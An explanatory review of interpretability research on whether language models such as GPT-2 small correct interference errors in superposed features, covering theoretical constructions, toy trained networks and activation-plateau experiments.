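# Do neural networks correct errors in some features more than in others? The evidence and the tests

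## Errors, features and correction in a neural network

Error correction means restoring a signal that noise has altered. A digital circuit whose valid levels are 0 and 1 volt does this routinely, for example by turning an input of 0.2 volts into an output of 0. Nobody knows for certain whether large language models do the same with the quantities they compute internally. The question belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. According to one line of theory, a network that packs many concepts into little space has to correct errors in order to compute reliably. In experiments, researchers who slightly alter a model's internal state often find that the output hardly changes, and they find whole regions around ordinary internal states, called activation plateaus, where this holds. The steady output may result from the correction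 that the theory predicts, but it also has possible causes that involve no correction.

### The residual stream and the layers that add to it

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little computing power to run, each vector has 768 entries, and twelve layers change it in turn. Each layer computes F(x) from the vector x and adds it to x, so the output is x + F(x). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one token position an activation.

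Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer adds its opposite. For example, an error that arises at layer 2 is still there at full size at layer 11 unless a layer in between cancels it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. It scores each position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 using a function called softmax, and writes a weighted average of what it reads from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, adds a constant called the bias, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back to the stream along a fixed direction. One simple choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which outputs 0 for any negative input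 and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 therefore has a threshold of 0.5, and outputs 0 unless its weighted sum exceeds it.

Before either part reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation. The layer's computation then depends on the direction of the activation and hardly at all on its length. If the stream grows from layer to layer, early errors and the early signal both make up a shrinking share of LayerNorm's output. LayerNorm is also nonlinear, and *Re-Examining LayerNorm* uses it as the activation function of a network that solves MNIST, a standard test of recognising handwritten digits.

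### Features that share the space

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the person under discussion being a woman. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later neuron computes a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with a read-off vector. The dot product measures how far the activation extends in the direction of that vector.

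*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines how accurately a feature must be readable from the activation, for features that are either absent (0) or present (1). A feature f is linearly represented with interference ε if there is a read-off vector r such that |r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x, where a(x) is the activation. The paper contrasts this with the weaker and more common requirement that a flat boundary separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. Separation allows an arbitrarily thin margin, and if the margin is too thin, the next layer may be unable to compute even a simple AND of that feature and another.

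A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap a little, an active feature causes interference, a small false reading on all the others.

A short calculation gives the size of the false reading. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, assume that a real activation in GPT-2 small contains on the order of 100 active features, out of perhaps 20,000. Suppose that each has strength 1 and that the directions are random. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or 0.036, with a random sign. A hundred such overlaps partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of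 their number and is typically about √(100/768) = 0.36. In general, s active features in d dimensions produce interference of about √(s/d) in the reading of an absent feature.

An interference of 0.36 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The false readings follow a bell curve, so about 8 percent of them exceed 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore mistake roughly 1,650 of the 19,900 absent features for present ones, against about 92 correct detections. Trained networks can have less interference than random directions produce. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks arrange their features in regular geometric shapes that limit the overlap, and that a feature's frequency and importance affect how much room it gets. Real features also differ in strength. The value of 0.36 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows why people expect noise to be a problem for networks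 in superposition.

### Making a disturbance and measuring its effect

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features, so experimenters mostly cannot observe interference directly. Instead, they add an error of their own and see what happens to it. They run the model on a text, store the activation at an early layer, replace it with an altered vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This is called activation patching. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) treats the rest of the run as a mathematical function of the patched activation, with the prompt held fixed. This is a good way to think of all these experiments, which map how that function changes around a point.

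Researchers alter the activation in different ways. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, add a multiple of a chosen direction, a + αd, and increase α. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe moving step by step from the activation of one text to that of another. The third method keeps the length of the activation constant and rotates it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotation by an angle α as

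a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · u,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the original activation and u is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1. Rotation separates the effect of direction from the effect of size. It has a side effect, though. At 40 degrees the cosine is 0.77, so the altered vector contains a new component and also holds every feature that was already active at 77 percent of its strength. Some of the response may come from the loss and some from the addition.

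Experimenters measure the response by comparing the disturbed run with the undisturbed one. They may use the distance between the two activations at a late layer, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The two measures can disagree. An error that no later layer uses stays in the residual stream, so it adds to the late-layer distance but doesn't change the predictions. A small divergence by itself therefore shows only insensitivity, meaning a small or absent response, whatever the cause.

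### When a small response counts as correction

Suppose a feature has valid values 0 and 1, and interference or an experimenter has pushed it from 0 to 0.2. The useful measure is the relative error, which is the deviation divided by the gap between the valid values at the same layer. Here it is 0.2/1 = 0.2.

If a layer then multiplies everything by 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.1, but the valid values also move, to 0 and 0.5. The relative error is 0.1/0.5, still 0.2, so absent and present are exactly as hard for a later neuron to distinguish as before. An experimenter who measures distances will nevertheless report that the network has halved the disturbance.

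In the next example, nothing changes the stream, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 reads the feature. The neuron outputs zero at 0.2, just as it would at 0, so the error does not affect its output. But the 0.2 remains in the stream. If two more layers each add an error of the same size and sign, the reading rises to 0.6, and a later neuron with the same threshold fires when it should not.

Finally, suppose a layer writes −0.18 into the stream, which reduces the feature from 0.2 to 0.02. If the valid values are still 0 and 1, the relative error has also fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, and the layer has corrected the error. A layer that writes −0.9 times the value it reads also writes −0.18 in response to 0.2, but it reduces a valid 1 to 0.1. The valid values are then 0 and 0.1, so the relative error is still 0.2. An experimenter who disturbs only absent features cannot tell the two layers apart.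 Correction has to move a disturbed value back towards its valid value and preserve the difference between valid values, so a test has to check both.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to build a layer that passes:

F(x) = −0.9 · ReLU(x) + 1.8 · ReLU(x − 0.25) − 1.8 · ReLU(x − 0.75).

Adding this function's output to the stream leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, moves 0.2 to 0.02 and moves 0.8 to 0.98. It moves 0.6 to 0.69, and a few more layers of the same kind would bring it closer to 1. If an error is larger than half the gap between 0 and 1, the value ends up clean but wrong. A correcting network should thus respond very little to small disturbances and rather suddenly to larger ones.

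Correcting interference in superposition requires a nonlinear function. A linear layer that acts on one feature scales error and signal by the same factor, so it can never lower the relative error. When there are fewer features than dimensions, a linear layer can still help by subtracting the overlap between feature directions exactly, but in superposition that exact solution no longer exists. Nonlinearity alone is not enough, because the neuron with a threshold described above is nonlinear and the error in the stream survives it. Knowing that a flat response comes from a ReLU or a softmax therefore does little to establish whether the network corrects errors, which requires comparing the relative error before and after.

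Even a good corrector may treat the two valid values differently. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a slightly negative bias cuts off small positive interference, and larger weights make up for the signal that the bias removes. For instance, with a weight of 1.25 and a bias of −0.25, a ReLU turns 0.2 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. But it also turns 0.8 into 0.75, so the error on a present feature grows by a quarter. This trade-off can be worthwhile when nearly all features are absent at any moment.

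Vaintrob (2026), in *A tale of three theories*, describes the ideal as rounding every feature to the nearest whole number. Vaintrob reports that when nearly all features should be 0, a network trained in the obvious way, by penalising the average squared error over all features, does very well by returning 0 for everything. That output is free of noise but useless for further computation, so Vaintrob had to reweight the penalty to discourage this solution. A network that always returns 0 would be perfectly stable in a disturbance experiment.

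### What it means to protect a feature

Researchers and commentators often say that a network "protects" its features, which can mean at least three things. The simplest is that a feature's value stays steady under disturbance. Even a network that always returns 0 meets this standard for all its features.

In a stricter sense, error correction removes interference but leaves the feature responsive, so the stray 0.2 should vanish and a real change from 0 to 1 should come through. Feature-specific error correction, a term that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduced, is correction in this sense. They define it as lower sensitivity to disturbances along generic directions than to disturbances along feature directions. The features that the network protects are therefore the ones an experimenter can disturb most easily, by pushing along their directions. A push of length 1 in a random direction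 spreads over thousands of features and moves each reading by about 0.036, which a threshold removes. A push of the same length along one feature's direction moves that feature's reading by 1, which the network should treat as a real signal.

In the comparative sense, a network does either of these things more for one feature than for another. For example, it might return the marker for French to within 0.02 of its valid value, but the marker for past tense only to within 0.1. Evidence that features as a class differ from random directions does not bear on this claim, because the network might treat every feature the same way. A lower error in one feature also does not show that the network corrects that feature more. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, one feature can have a dimension of its own while others share one, and that feature then receives less interference to correct. A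 fair comparison has to apply equal errors to both features and express the result as relative error, because a feature whose valid values lie far apart can tolerate a larger error without any correction.

### Four explanations for a small response

The first explanation is that superposition requires correction. Hänni and colleagues argue that interference could otherwise grow exponentially from layer to layer, and they construct layers that reduce it. Their construction lets features share neurons. The three-neuron design above would need 60,000 neurons for 20,000 features, and each MLP in GPT-2 small has only 3,072. If something like their construction operates in language models, the relative error of a slightly disturbed feature should fall as the activation passes through the layers. Pushes along feature directions should overcome the correction at shorter lengths than random pushes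 or pushes along mixtures of features. An even mixture of two perpendicular feature directions gives each only 0.71 of the push, so if each feature has its own threshold, the push must be longer to cross either one.

Finding that a network corrects errors would not establish how the correction arose. *Simple versus Short*, a theoretical note on Bayesian learning, describes a setting in which the bias towards simple solutions includes a bias towards error correction at run time. A network might therefore acquire error correction even if it doesn't need it for superposition.

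The second explanation, from a commenter named Lawrence, requires no special machinery. Lawrence replied to Heimersheim and Mendel that two modest assumptions would produce their results even without superposition. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text. When the model gets the same exam question after different sets of worked examples, its activations will differ slightly but the right answer stays the same, so a model that answers correctly has to be insensitive to these differences. The second is that later layers read information along particular directions. Most random pushes are nearly perpendicular to those directions and barely change what the layers read, whereas a push along one of them changes it a great deal.

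Read-off alone can make the response to some directions much larger than the response to a random one, provided the later layers read few directions. Suppose that, on a given prompt, these layers read 50 perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional space and respond in proportion. A random push of length 1 changes the 50 readings by a combined √(50/768) = 0.26, while a push of the same length along one of the 50 directions changes them by 1. This fourfold difference comes from geometry, without any threshold or correction. If the layers read 20,000 random directions at equal strength, the two responses would be 5.1 and 5.2, and an experimenter would hardly notice the gap. Proportional read-off also implies that a push along an even mixture of two perpendicular directions, both equally well read, has the same effect as a push of the same length along either one alone. This prediction distinguishes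 it from the first explanation.

Heimersheim replied to Lawrence that correct behaviour describes what the model achieves but not how, and that something in the network has to keep an early disturbance from growing into a late one. He conceded that this need not be the mechanism in the superposition theory, and mentioned ReLUs with thresholds as one of many candidates. His objection seems right as far as it goes, but it also counts against his own position, because thresholds need not correct anything either.

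The third explanation is that networks contain many functions with flat stretches, which produce flat responses. Shinkle gives softmax as an example. Suppose an attention head compares two positions with scores of 5 and 0. The second receives a weight of 0.007. Raising its score to 1 increases the weight to only 0.018, but the weight reaches 0.27 at a score of 4 and 0.5 at a score of 5. The response is flat at first and then steep, as on a plateau, even though nothing has been corrected. Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a student's thesis proposal, makes a more general point. For any activation and any tolerance, a continuous function has a neighbourhood around that activation in which its output changes by less than the tolerance. This is true of networks with random weights as well as trained ones. We therefore learn nothing from the mere existence of a flat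 region, though we may learn something from its size and shape. If generic nonlinearity is the full explanation, flat regions of similar size should also appear in untrained networks and around artificial activations that no text produces. The error should persist in the stream, and the directions that break the flatness should have no systematic connection with concepts.

The last explanation does involve correction, but the correction doesn't depend on individual features. The activations that real text produces may fill only a thin, curved region of the 768-dimensional space, and the layers may move an activation that has left this region back towards it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer this as an alternative explanation of their own results, and Nonaka conjectures that MLP layers move the stream towards a nearby real activation. If so, a push out of the region should fade, while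 a push along it, towards the activation of some other text, should persist. It should make no difference whether the push corresponds to a single concept or to the many differences between two unrelated sentences. Mixtures are a weaker test if this explanation is right, because a mixture of two concept directions could be less typical of real activations than either direction alone.

These explanations overlap. Any correction probably works through thresholds, and correcting interference tends to make a network behave correctly on ordinary text. An experiment can distinguish the explanations only where their predictions differ: on untrained networks, on artificial activations, on directions that match real differences in everything but meaning, on mixtures, and above all on the relative error. The relative error is the hardest to obtain because computing it requires the feature's direction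 and its valid values at every layer. Experimenters have to guess both for a language model, but in a small network built for the purpose they can choose the features and know their valid values from the start.

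## Small networks whose features are known

Researchers who design a network by hand know its features and can calculate the size of every error. Hänni and colleagues use this approach to study how much a network can compute when its features overlap. Their design includes an error-correction layer of the kind that experimenters later looked for in GPT-2.

### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

In the basic task, each input has m features, each either 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1. The network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron per pair solves this exactly, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals the AND of x₁ and x₂. But with a thousand features, this design needs 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

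Hänni and colleagues instead give each neuron a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of them are present. The AND of two particular features is the average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature has a 5 percent chance of belonging to any given neuron's subset. Each feature then feeds about 500 neurons, and any two features share about 25. If both features are present, those 25 neurons all output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is present, along with some third feature, all 25 should output 0. But on average 1.25 of them also have the third feature in their subsets and output 1, which raises the average to 0.05. Each additional active feature adds about another 0.05, so the method works only when few features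 are active at once.

Those are typical values. Among half a million pairs, some will by chance share many more neurons with a third feature, and the proof needs extra neurons to limit the error for them too. For a fixed s and a tolerated error ε, the construction uses on the order of log⁸ m / ε² neurons. Because log⁸ m eventually grows more slowly than m², the saving is enormous if m is large enough. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and ε = 0.1, however, the formula gives about 500 million neurons for 1,000 features, a thousand times more than the design with one neuron per pair. The two break even at around 400,000 features. The proof is not designed to minimize the number of neurons, and the 10,000-neuron example suggests that a practical version could be much smaller. Still, the theorem establishes only how the number of neurons grows, not how many a real network would need.

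So far each input has had a dimension to itself. If the inputs are in superposition too, the first layer's weights can absorb the read-off vectors, and the required width grows roughly as √m. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3), which is the width of the multi-layer version.)

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs, in the sense that a read-off vector exists for each. They conclude that finding a direction that encodes a concept does not show that the network uses that direction. In disturbance experiments, a push along an unused feature direction may therefore have no more effect than a random push.

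### Rounding between layers

A second AND layer receives slightly wrong readings, and each of its neurons adds up many of them. If every layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and an absent feature would look like a present one. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers.

The correction layer copies each feature to a random set of about √(d/s) of the d neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each neuron. Without errors, each neuron would receive a whole number, which is 0 if none of its features is present and 1 or −1 if one is. The neuron, built from eight ReLUs, rounds what it receives to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. This gives the correct number as long as the error is less than 1/3. The layer then undoes the signs and averages over each feature's neurons to get the feature's cleaned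 value.

Suppose there are a million such neurons and two million features, four of them present. Each feature goes to 500 neurons, and each neuron draws on 1,000 features. If every reading is off by 0.002 in a random direction, the errors at one neuron add up to about 0.002 × √1000 = 0.06, and rounding removes them. The output still contains some interference, because features occasionally share a neuron, and one shared neuron in 500 changes a reading by 0.002. This error does not accumulate, because it comes from the new encoding and does not depend on the incoming errors.

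Hänni and colleagues use these layers to prove that a network can carry out any sufficiently sparse computation made of two-input logic gates, even if the number of steps grows as a power of m. The network has two layers per step and a width of about m^(2/3) · s², ignoring logarithmic factors, and it is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs. A width of d is therefore enough for about d^1.5 features when few are active.

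For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, d^1.5 is about 21,000, which is close to the 20,000 features that Heimersheim and Mendel assume. But they also assume 100 active features, and the proof requires the number of active features, s, to stay below about d^(1/3), which is 9 here. With 100 active features, the layer would copy each feature to about three neurons, and each neuron would receive about 72 features. At an interference of 0.36 per reading, the errors at a neuron would add up to about 3, while rounding can only correct errors up to 1/3. If these estimates are even roughly right, GPT-2 small cannot be running this correction layer as designed. It might have less interference than random directions produce, or a better way of removing it.

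The networks in the proofs also have no residual stream. Each layer replaces the whole activation, so the correction layer can write a clean copy in new feature directions and the old copy disappears. A transformer layer would have to either cancel the error in the stream or write the clean copy in other directions and leave the faulty one in place. In the second case, an experimenter who measured only along the old directions would see no correction, even though later layers could read a corrected value.

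### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that a correcting network can exist, but Hänni and colleagues do not prove that computing in superposition requires correction. Errors could grow exponentially in their own construction without the correction layers, while a different construction might keep errors small in another way. They also call the plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism.

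In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on network size. Suppose a network must compute m′ particular ANDs, chosen from all the possible pairs. A different choice requires different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to identify the choice, which takes roughly m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the layers are n by n, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). The argument depends only on how much information the weights hold, so it covers any architecture and allows some wrong answers. For the same reason, we cannot conclude from it whether the network has to correct errors along the way.

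Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. In its simplest part, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Each input adds 1 to the channel and a bias subtracts 1, so the channel is active only if both inputs are present. The network then averages over the channel, encodes the result for the next step and uses thresholds to turn everything below 1/2 into exactly 0. The output has no error, so the network can chain any number of steps. This design therefore also removes errors after every step, and neither group presents a deep network in superposition that works without this.

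Adler and Shavit's narrower network has a stricter limit on active features, and its basic version allows only two at a time. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by about v · 2^v · log m. Without the logarithm, that factor is about 10,000 for ten active features and 10^32 for a hundred. The corresponding factor in the construction by Hänni and colleagues is s² for s active features, or 100 and 10,000. If real activations contain a hundred active features, Adler and Shavit's network would be far too wide to be practical, despite its better dependence on m′.

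*Compressed Computation* (2025) examines dense circuits for the universal AND task in a toy model. It points out that both constructions are sparse and that their error bounds hold only asymptotically, as network size grows. A trained network of ordinary size could therefore learn a different solution.

### A network trained to remove noise

Some of these ideas also appear in trained networks. Adler and Shavit cite later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit in which output channels appeared in small networks after ordinary training. In January 2026, Vaintrob, who helped design the correction layer, tested the correction step by training a network to do only that.

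In one version, the input has 3,072 features. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, and Vaintrob adds a little random noise to all of them. The network has to return the clean values. It has a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, so there are too few for each feature to have its own. The neurons have no biases and apply the function tanh(x)³, which is very flat near 0 and levels off at 1 and −1. Vaintrob trained the network with the reweighted penalty described earlier.

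After training, the weights from features to neurons formed a large cluster around 0 and smaller clusters around 1.5 and −1.5. In effect, each feature was connected to a set of neurons that looked randomly chosen. Vaintrob compared the loss near randomly chosen patterns with the loss of the learned one, and concluded that a random pattern describes the solution well. Hänni and colleagues use the same kind of code in their correction layer, where random weights of −1, 0 and 1 connect features to neurons. Vaintrob also trained a network with the same total number of weights but more neurons than features. In that network, each neuron handled at most one feature, and the weights converged to only five values.

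The choice of tanh(x)³ makes the result less surprising, because the function itself suppresses small inputs. If a neuron receives 1.5 from a present feature, it outputs 0.74, and if it receives noise of 0.2, it outputs 0.008. The relative error falls from 0.13 to 0.01 in a single neuron, regardless of training, though training still had to find a code that uses this rounding. Vaintrob also repeated the experiment with a different loss and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. The weights again formed clusters, but the pattern was more complicated, and the values in some clusters depended on those in others.

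Vaintrob's experiment shows that gradient descent can find a code for correcting errors in superposition when the network is trained directly to correct them. Language models are trained to predict text, and correcting errors would at most help them do that. The denoiser's features are known, so it is also a useful reference case for tests that compare single directions with mixtures of them.

All features in this task are equally frequent and important. But because there are more features than neurons, some pairs inevitably overlap more than others, which scatters the weights in each cluster around its centre. Small differences in how well a network corrects errors in different features can therefore arise by accident.

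### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Researchers have separately disputed whether networks learn to compute in superposition when the task doesn't require them to remove noise. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues appeared to have an example in 2025. Their network has 100 inputs, most of them 0 at any moment and the others between −1 and 1. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection supplies the x, so the network's 50 ReLU neurons are left to compute 100 ReLU functions.

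The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and omit the rest. When an omitted feature is active, the missing ReLU(x) adds an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network's average was lower, about 0.06. Its error was also about the same for every feature, unlike the obvious solution's, so the neurons seemed to be computing all 100 functions together.

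The residual connection was responsible. Braun and colleagues gave each input a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Two such directions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each x plus small multiples of the other active inputs, and the neurons can reduce the loss by subtracting these multiples. In another 2025 study, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues replaced the residual connection with an explicit term in the target. Their neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs, and the researchers could choose the size of M.

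With M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution. As M grew, the loss at first fell almost in proportion to the size of M, then rose again when M became large. Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether M only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. They trained a network with M, then continued training without it, and the loss immediately jumped to the level of the obvious solution or above.

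The additional job probably reduces the total error because M makes some input directions contribute more to the target than others. The 50 neurons can cover only about 50 independent directions in the space of 100 inputs. They would miss half of the target if all directions contributed equally, but they miss less when they cover the 50 strongest. The trained weights fit this explanation, since they lay mostly within the 50 strongest directions of M, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the network.

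This does involve a kind of error correction. The stream has ten times as many dimensions as features, so a linear operation can remove the overlaps, and the network had learned to remove part of them. The apparent computation in superposition was largely this linear clean-up.

Bushnaq then suggested changing the loss. The usual squared error penalizes a few large errors relatively lightly. Errors of 0 and 1 on two features give a total loss of 1, while errors of 0.8 on both give 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. With fourth powers the order reverses, because the second total falls to about 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82 while the first stays at 1. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that with fourth powers in the loss and no residual connection, which leaves no mixing to exploit, the 50 neurons learned all 100 functions about equally well. Every exponent above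 2 that was tested led to the same kind of solution, while the squared error again produced a network that ignored half the features.

The researchers could also explain most of how this network works. Each feature strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and slightly inhibits the others. Each neuron therefore belongs to about a dozen codewords. The codewords need not overlap much, because there are almost 16 million ways to choose six neurons out of 50. The output weights read each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers moved the activity that one feature produced to the codeword neurons of another. The network's output then indicated the second feature.

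The researchers built a network from the learned codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was only 13 percent above that of the trained network. The best hand-designed code came within 12 percent, but random codes not adjusted to reduce overlaps were 90 percent worse. Keeping the overlaps small evidently matters more than which neurons go with which feature.

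*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* makes a good case that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that error correction comes with it. The network deals with interference by making all its outputs somewhat too small. This shrinks the false signals on absent features along with the real signals, so the relative error doesn't change. The task gives the network little opportunity to do better, because any value between 0 and 1 is a valid output and there are no gaps between valid values that would let it round errors away. And with a single hidden layer, errors can't accumulate across layers. The paper leaves open whether a deeper network would develop something like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

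A related network comes closer to correcting errors. Gibson (2026) trained this network, which has one hidden layer, to output the same fixed value for every active input, whatever its strength. The network also learned binary codewords. Because the target has discrete values, an error in an input's strength should disappear from the output.

### Interference in a trained language model

If language models corrected all their interference, none of it would affect their predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, tests this in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream.

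The researchers first split the model's MLP into 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated the virtual weights, which measure how strongly each token, position and feature acts on every other component through the stream. The model has 2.9 million actual parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, so it cannot set them all independently. Some are by-products of having to pass everything through 256 dimensions. The researchers call these by-products interference weights when they are useless or harmful.

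In one example, the model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN", however, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The direct path as a whole ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three paths. Each path's errors remain, but they differ from path to path, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

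To find out how much such connections matter, the researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changes the predictions and whether removing it would raise or lower the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" changes the predictions about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token, but any effect it does have is harmful. Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least influence raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1 percent on average. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats, which lowered that probability by about 10 percent. The most influential weights were overwhelmingly helpful and had ten times as much influence as any harmful weight.

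So interference reaches this model's output, and the model has not fully corrected it. The effect is mostly tiny, but this isn't evidence of correction, because a false signal hardly matters if it favours a continuation that is already very unlikely or if other paths outweigh it. Sometimes a large weight has little effect because another one cancels it. For a feature that responds to line breaks, for example, the largest positive weights came from the token's position, which has no obvious connection with line breaks. The attention path carried an opposing signal about position, and the two added up to a nearly constant value.

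How far this applies to larger models is uncertain. A one-layer model has no later layers to repair errors, so it would show uncorrected interference even if deeper models corrected theirs well. Transformer Circuits Thread also cites an earlier observation about Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's full-size models. Many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. The researchers suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. If they were right, much of the potential interference in a large model needs no correction, because the features that would cause it are not active at the same time as the features it would affect.

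## Flat regions around real activations in GPT-2

Hänni and colleagues calculate errors feature by feature in the networks they design, but nobody can do this for GPT-2. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested a consequence of the theory that can be checked without knowing the features. If a network corrects small errors, the activations it computes from real text should lie in the middle of flat regions, and vectors that no text produces generally should not.

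### Real and synthetic starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the activation at the last position after the first of the twelve layers. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the other nine positions stayed intact and later layers could still read from them. They moved the activation in random directions, both by adding vectors and by rotating it up to 180 degrees, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the late-layer distance.

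They then applied the same kind of disturbance to synthetic activation vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The entries of a synthetic vector therefore vary together roughly as they do in a real one, but the vector doesn't come from any text.

Around real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Around synthetic ones it rose immediately.

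The 40° rotation moves an activation by 2 sin 20°, or 0.68 times its length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical length of about 56 at this layer, so the activation moves by about 38. The average distance between the activations of two unrelated texts is about 40 in that paper's data, and Heimersheim and Mendel put it at about 50. A random rotation can therefore move an activation almost as far as switching to a different text would, with little effect on the predictions.

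Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation is that a random push spreads over thousands of features and changes each only slightly. Suppose that 100 features are active with equal strength, in nearly perpendicular directions. Each has a strength of about 56/√100 = 5.6. At 40 degrees, the new component has a length of 56 · sin 40° = 36, and if its direction is uniformly random, it changes a typical feature's reading by 36/√768 = 1.3. That is 0.23 of an active feature's strength, so a threshold at half strength would remove most such changes. The matched random directions in the experiment had a larger effect than uniformly random ones, so 0.23 is probably too low.

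The three-neuron correction layer described earlier shows why the theory predicts a difference between real and synthetic starting points. The layer shrinks a deviation near 0 or 1 to a tenth of its size, but it multiplies a small difference by 1.9 between 0.25 and 0.75. If the features of real activations are close to valid values, they lie where the layer shrinks disturbances. A synthetic activation is likely to have many features at intermediate values, where the layer amplifies disturbances.

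The comparison also guards against trivial explanations, such as the flat start of the KL divergence itself. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and a disturbance increases the difference between their scores in proportion to its size, from 0 to 4. The divergence is 0.02 when the difference is 0.4, 0.43 when it is 2, and 1.33 when it is 4. The first tenth of the disturbance causes only 1.5 percent of the final divergence, even though no layer has suppressed anything. Giglemiani and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where the divergence followed a step-like curve even when they disturbed the final layer, just before the model converts activations into predictions.

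This effect is present at both kinds of starting point, so it cannot easily explain the contrast between them. It could still contribute, since the divergence also depends on how confident the undisturbed prediction is. It therefore matters that Giglemiani and colleagues found the contrast in late-layer distances too. They made 1,000 disturbances from each of four kinds of starting point and recorded how far each could go before the distance after the last layer passed 20. Real activations tolerated the largest disturbances. But the distance rose in a straight line before the jump, with a slope that varied from case to case, so the word "plateau" fits this measure only loosely.

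Two of the four kinds of starting point came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions. Researchers call these directions SAE latents and often use them as estimates of a network's features. A typical activation had about 21 active latents, and the strongest accounted for roughly half of the total strength. For the first kind, Giglemiani and colleagues replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often, and kept the strengths. For the second, they also matched the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

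If a network rounds each feature separately, any sparse combination of features at normal strengths should be a valid state with a plateau around it. But the simple replacements had the least flat surroundings of all four kinds, and the surroundings of those with matched angles were about as flat as those of vectors from the normal distribution. The autoencoder's inaccuracy doesn't explain this, because its reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus. Either SAE latents are not the features that the network rounds, or the network is stable only around combinations that occur in text. The second possibility would favour a general return to familiar activations over feature-by-feature correction. Replacing all the latents doesn't test Heimersheim and Mendel's milder prediction that a plateau should survive adding or removing a couple of them.

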